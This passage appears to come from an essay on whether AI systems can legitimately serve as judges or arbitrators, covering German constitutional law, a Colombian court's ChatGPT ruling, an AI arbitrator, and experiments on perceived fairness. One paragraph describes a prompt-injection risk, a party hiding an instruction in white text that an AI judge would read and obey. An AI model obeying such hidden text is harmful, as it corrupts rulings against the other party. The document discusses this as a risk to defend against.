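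Financial auditors have long had detailed accounting rules, and they can compare the cash a company claims with what its bank reports. Frontier AI auditors have no comparable rulebook, and nobody outside the company holds a second set of records. If accounting needs both audits and signatures, even though errors are easier to establish there, audits alone are probably not enough for frontier AI.

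A comparable law for frontier AI could require a named executive to sign each risk report. Nobody can honestly certify that a new model will never cause a catastrophe, so the signature would have to cover things the executive can know, such as whether the auditors received all the important evidence, including internal warnings, and whether the redactions make the public version misleading. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already makes a nominated individual answer for safety information in this way. Executives might respond by discouraging staff from putting warnings in writing, so auditors would still need to interview engineers privately and publish what they learn without first asking the company to confirm it.

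## Judges: whether accurate rulings would be enough

Someone who believes that a tax office, an insurer or a carmaker made a wrong decision can go to court, and the court's ruling normally settles the matter. Only another judge can correct a judge's mistake about what the law required, which makes it hard to set an output requirement for courts. Many legal systems rely on a strict decider requirement instead.

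### Laws that reserve judging to people

Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges". Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law, and a federal statute requires them to have full legal training and social skills. German lawyers generally conclude that only a human can be a judge, so parliament could not let a program serve as one by ordinary statute.

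German courts still automate some of their work. A creditor can apply for a payment order, which a court may issue by machine without examining whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, without having to give reasons, and an objection can send the dispute to a judge. Most debtors never object, so the automated order often determines who pays. The procedure is compatible with Article 92 because the order does not rule on who is right, and a debtor who wants a ruling can get one from a judge.

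Under the EU's AI Act, software that helps courts interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, will count as high-risk from December 2027. The legislators add in recital 61 that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but is not binding by itself, and the binding articles require only human oversight of the software. National constitutions probably protect human judging more firmly than the Act does.

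*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) repeats a widespread report that Estonia was building a system to decide small claims of up to €7,000. In 2022, Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing a robot judge.

### The Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT

In Colombia, the mother of an autistic boy asked the courts to make his health insurer waive the fees for his therapies and cover his transport. She won, and the insurer appealed. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, upheld the order. He had put several questions to ChatGPT and printed the answers in his ruling. ChatGPT answered yes when he asked whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, which was close to the question he had to decide.

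The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of August 2024 and held that Padilla had not violated the right to due process. He had based his decision on Colombian statutes and case law before he consulted ChatGPT, so the program had not taken his place. The Court allowed judges to use AI under several conditions:

- They may not let it replace their own reasoning, which includes assessing the evidence and deciding the case.
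- They must disclose that they used it and explain what for.
- They must verify what it produces, and they remain responsible for the ruling.
- They must protect the parties' personal data.

The Court also told the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did that December.

Most of these conditions concern the judge's conduct. Verification comes closest to a requirement on the output, but the judge who used the program does the checking. The Court's main test, whether the judge decided before asking, is also hard to apply. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and looked up the statutes afterwards could write the same ruling as Padilla. Disclosure shows that a judge used AI, but not how much the judge relied on it. An appeal court could learn more from the time-stamped record of the conversation, if judges had to keep it.

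### An arbitrator that both parties accept

AI can play a larger role in private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association, which organises the settlement of disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties want decided on documents alone, so it does not have to judge whether a witness is lying. Both parties must agree to use it.

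The association developed the system using more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties check that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and validates.

In arbitration, the parties' consent replaces the public authority that a judge needs. But arbitration offers little protection against a wrong result. American courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator was corrupt or exceeded their powers, but generally not because the arbitrator misread the contract. The human reviewer is therefore usually the only safeguard against the AI system's mistakes, and a reviewer who starts from a finished draft is prone to automation bias.

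### Volokh's test

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks a judge's opinions matter for their quality, not for who wrote them. In a 2019 article, he proposed that experts compare opinions written by a program and by human judges without knowing which is which. If the program's opinions were at least as persuasive as an average judge's, he argued, people should be willing to let it decide. In a sentence that Chen and colleagues quote, he asks only whether AI judges "are at least as fair as human judges".

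Much of this is sensible. Governments and parliaments already read candidates' past opinions when they choose senior judges. A blind comparison prevents the experts from marking a program down just for being a program, and it measures machines against the judges litigants actually get, some of whom are careless or prejudiced.

A persuasive opinion can still reach the wrong result. If a language model writes two opinions on the same dispute, one for the builder and one for the homeowner, and the experts rate both excellent, their ratings measure how well it writes, not who should have won. An opinion can also misdescribe the evidence convincingly, so the experts would have to read the whole file for each case. They would also need to review many cases, because by the rule of three, 300 opinions without a serious error would still be compatible with a rate of one serious error per hundred.

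### What counts as right in a contested case

The experts also need a standard. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park. A lorry clearly breaks the rule and a child's toy car does not, but competent judges could disagree about an electric scooter. Legal philosophers call this the *open texture* of law. In 1977 the human rights scholar Anthony D'Amato imagined computers replacing judges, but assumed that the law had first become completely determinable. Chen and colleagues point out that the law is not completely determinable and probably never will be.

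Predicting whether a higher court would uphold a ruling is different from ruling correctly. Programs have long been good at such predictions. In a 2004 study of the US Supreme Court, a simple statistical model predicted 75 percent of the outcomes in one term, while legal experts predicted 59 percent. If a ruling counted as correct whenever a higher court would uphold it, then each time the Supreme Court split five to four, four of the country's most senior judges would count as mistaken. By the same standard, a program that upheld racially segregated schools in 1930 would have counted as correct, because nearly every American court would have agreed with it.

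Another possible standard is agreement with other judges. Suppose all competent judges would decide 80 of 100 cases the same way and split evenly on the other 20. A program that gets the 80 clear cases right will agree with a randomly chosen judge in about 90 cases, because it will match that judge in half of the contested ones however it rules. A human judge who gets the clear cases right will also score about 90. Agreement rates can therefore reveal mistakes in clear cases, but not which of two competent deciders handles contested cases better. Contested cases are also more common in court than in legal disputes generally, because people tend to settle when they can see who would win.

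Researchers asked about 30 US federal judges to decide a simulated war crimes appeal, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges responded to the defendant and hardly at all to the precedent. When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same materials to the language model GPT-4o in 2025, it did the opposite. Someone who thinks judges should apply precedent strictly will prefer the model, while someone who wants them to temper the law with mercy will prefer the judges. Anyone scoring the rulings for accuracy would first have to choose between these views.

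Different models would also decide differently. Engel describes a test of four language models on moral dilemmas in which one person must die to save five. All four were willing to divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude was very reluctant to intervene and the other three were not. Instructions to reason differently worked well on Gemini but hardly at all on Llama. A justice ministry that bought one of these models for its courts would be choosing, perhaps without knowing it, some of the values those courts used to decide hard cases.

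Accuracy is a strong argument for letting a machine decide clear cases. In a contested case, however, the judge has to choose between defensible answers, and in many courts that choice becomes a precedent that binds other people. A record of correct rulings in clear cases does not show who should have the power to make that choice.

### Reasons and the opacity of human judges

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari argue that even correct decisions can lack democratic legitimacy. If a judge convicts a guilty defendant by tossing a coin, the verdict is correct, but nothing connects it to the law or the evidence. Citizens need to be able to see that courts treat them as equals and carry out the laws their parliament made, so a decision must rest on reasons that apply the law to the particular case, and the people affected must have access to those reasons.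 The theorists think machine learning tends to meet neither condition, because it sorts people by their statistical similarity to others and nobody can fully explain how it does so.

They were writing about systems that produce a score or a category, whereas a language model can write ten pages of reasons that cite the statute and discuss the evidence. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer, but a human judge's reasons may not either. A judge who dislikes a defendant may decide first and find the legal arguments later. As Engel puts it, the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, although people have had thousands of years of practice in dealing with each other.

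A machine is not unfit to judge merely because nobody can see inside it. Written reasons are useful even if they leave out the judge's real motives, because the losing party can use them to show that a cited precedent does not exist or that the judge ignored a document. An appeal court can then overturn the ruling. Lawyers could challenge a machine's reasons in the same way.

One advantage of machine judges is that a court could rerun a case with the defendant's name, sex or nationality changed and see whether the result changed too. A court can't do this with a human judge, who would remember the first hearing.

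AI judges also have weaknesses that human judges do not share. Engel warns that a party could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, which a model would read but a person would not see. A fault in a model that every court uses affects every courtroom, whereas a judge's prejudice affects only one. When human judges disagree, their conflicting rulings alert higher courts to unclear law. If a single model decided every scooter case the same way, the law would look settled even though nobody had thought about it.

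Beckman and the other two theorists would accept opaque systems if the decision to introduce them was public and reasoned, and if people could appeal to a body that did not use them. A machine could then decide small claims at first instance but not on appeal. France already has a similar rule for administrative decisions. Contested questions would reach human judges only if the losing party could afford to appeal. Those judges would also need a new form of training, because many now learn by deciding the simple cases that the machine would take over.

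Another objection is that a machine may be unable to give the parties a real hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of deciding because the parties take part by presenting proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron similarly sees such procedures as a way of respecting people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, Fuller's view implies that a hearing before it is a sham. Part of this objection can be tested by checking whether a better argument changes the ruling and an irrelevant one does not. But a machine could pass that test without understanding anyone, and people who think respect requires understanding would still object.

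### Being good at deciding and being entitled to decide

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that arguments from accuracy do not address legitimacy, which concerns why someone may have power. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency describe how that person uses it. In the paper's example, someone who is excellent with money would manage an impulsive friend's finances better than the friend does, but this gives them no right to take over.

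The example is convincing, but a court case differs from it because someone other than the parties has to decide. The friend can manage their own money, but a builder and a homeowner who both claim the same €5,000 need a judge, and it seems reasonable to prefer the candidate who makes the fewest mistakes. Accuracy does not confer authority by itself, but it can be a good reason to give someone authority. For example, a government might appoint a law professor as a judge because she is brilliant, even though she had no power to sentence anyone before her appointment.

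On this view, a machine would also need someone to authorise it. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources of authority. One is consent, which must be informed and voluntary, and they think this is realistic mainly where little is at stake. Two construction companies with lawyers can probably consent to an AI arbitrator. A subcontractor who has to accept the arbitration clause to get work arguably cannot, and a defendant in a criminal trial has no choice of court.

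A second source is public reason, the idea that power is legitimate if its basic rules rest on reasons that every reasonable person could accept. But reasonable people disagree about details such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime, and anyone who designs a system for bail decisions has to settle that question.

They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives every citizen equal influence over the rules. If such authorisation can make rulings legitimate, their argument does not reserve judging to human beings. A parliament could pass a statute that let a particular program decide small claims, set the standard it had to meet and named a minister to answer for it. Under German law, the program would still lack personal legitimation, but the difference between legitimacy and accuracy does not by itself explain why a democracy should add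 that requirement.

Their argument is a stronger objection to a less noticed change, in which private companies gain influence over court decisions. When American courts began using the COMPAS risk score, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state. No voter or legislature had given the company that role. A court that lets its judges draft with a commercial language model gives the model's developer similar influence, even if a judge signs every ruling.

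### Experiments on acceptance

Whether people would accept machine judges is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues asked Americans to rate the fairness of invented proceedings, varying whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. According to NCSC (2023), an American organisation that supports state courts, the cases were about a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and all three decisions went against the person involved.

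Participants rated human judges as fairer than machine judges. A hearing raised the ratings of both, and a machine that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could seem as fair as a human who did not. An exploratory analysis traced the gap mainly to beliefs that human judges were more accurate and thorough, and less to doubts about whether the machine understood the person. Publishing error rates might therefore narrow the gap if the machine's were lower.

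Giving reasons has a similar effect. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach 2024, published in a journal in 2026) tested this on 4,250 people in Germany. The decisions came from public authorities, not courts, and concerned refugees' accommodation, daycare places and university admission. Each participant read letters from either an official or an automated system and rated their fairness on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far the ratings were above or below those for an official who gave no reasons, after adjusting for participants' age, education and similar differences.

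| Reasons in the letter | Official | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The criteria and what would have led to a different result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The criteria and why they led to this result | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Individual reasons cut the gap between official and machine to about 0.2 points. An automated letter with individual reasons also scored higher than an official's letter without them. Courts normally have to give reasons, so a machine judge would be compared with the officials in the bottom rows.

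People seem more sceptical about political decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes an April 2019 study in which 572 volunteers from a German online panel read about the EU's annual budget. They all saw the same pie chart of spending, but one group read that politicians had decided the budget, another that an AI system had, and a third that politicians had passed the AI's proposal.

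On five-point scales, participants rated the AI alone about half a point lower than the politicians for giving citizens a say, and about a third of a point lower for the fairness of the process and for their own acceptance of the result. They also thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals if AI had decided it (3.15 against 3.37). When politicians passed the AI's proposal, only the rating for citizens' say was detectably lower than for politicians alone. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment. Its 1,205 German participants thought citizens had slightly less say when AI helped choose sites for wind turbines, but their ratings of the process and the outcome did not detectably differ.

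It is less clear what people want from having a say. In the tax experiment reported in *Outcomes or participation* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023), students mainly seemed to want influence over where their money went, but voting also made them more honest whether or not they expected to like the result. Out of 30 units of tax owed, they paid an average of 4.3 when a random draw chose the recipient, 8.2 when the most popular recipient took everything and 11.5 when votes divided the money proportionally. Engel and colleagues had also predicted that having a say would make up for disliking the available recipients, but they found little sign of this. The experiment had 98 students instead of the planned 134, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

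### Why acceptance does not settle legitimacy

The newest experiments show that a court could easily win acceptance for using algorithms if it kept a human involved. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 participants rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar notice from a Dutch law journal, the human's review was either thorough or brief. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions, even when the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated joint decisions about as fair as human ones.

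A court could therefore adopt a machine's rulings, have a judge glance at each one and keep the public's approval. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing". Cigna's physicians rejected claims without opening the files, but a patient who knew only that a physician had signed the letter might have thought the procedure fair. In the German experiment, too, ratings rose when the decision came with a sentence that cited only compliance with the regulations, although this explained nothing. In the university case, an official who wrote that sentence scored as well as one who gave individual reasons.

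Stone and Mittelstadt explain why such approval cannot make a decider legitimate. People who call an institution legitimate usually believe that it meets some condition, such as following the law or treating people equally, and they can be wrong about that. The public admired Volkswagen and Enron until it learned what they had done. People are especially likely to be wrong about automated systems, because the workings of these systems are often secret and people stop questioning systems they use every day.

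Disapproval is just as unreliable, since the participants who doubted the AI's budget saw the same figures as everyone else. If a fair test showed that a court's program made fewer mistakes in clear cases, public distrust would not make those rulings less correct. Distrust would still be a practical problem, because people are more likely to obey courts they consider fair, so a parliament might reasonably delay the change.

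Surveys also average over people with different stakes. Most participants in these experiments read about a stranger's case and had no stake in the outcome. In the 2026 study, human review closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. Black Americans are imprisoned at several times the rate of white Americans, so they have more reason than most to ask what the reviewing judge did. A majority's approval cannot waive a defendant's right to a fair trial.
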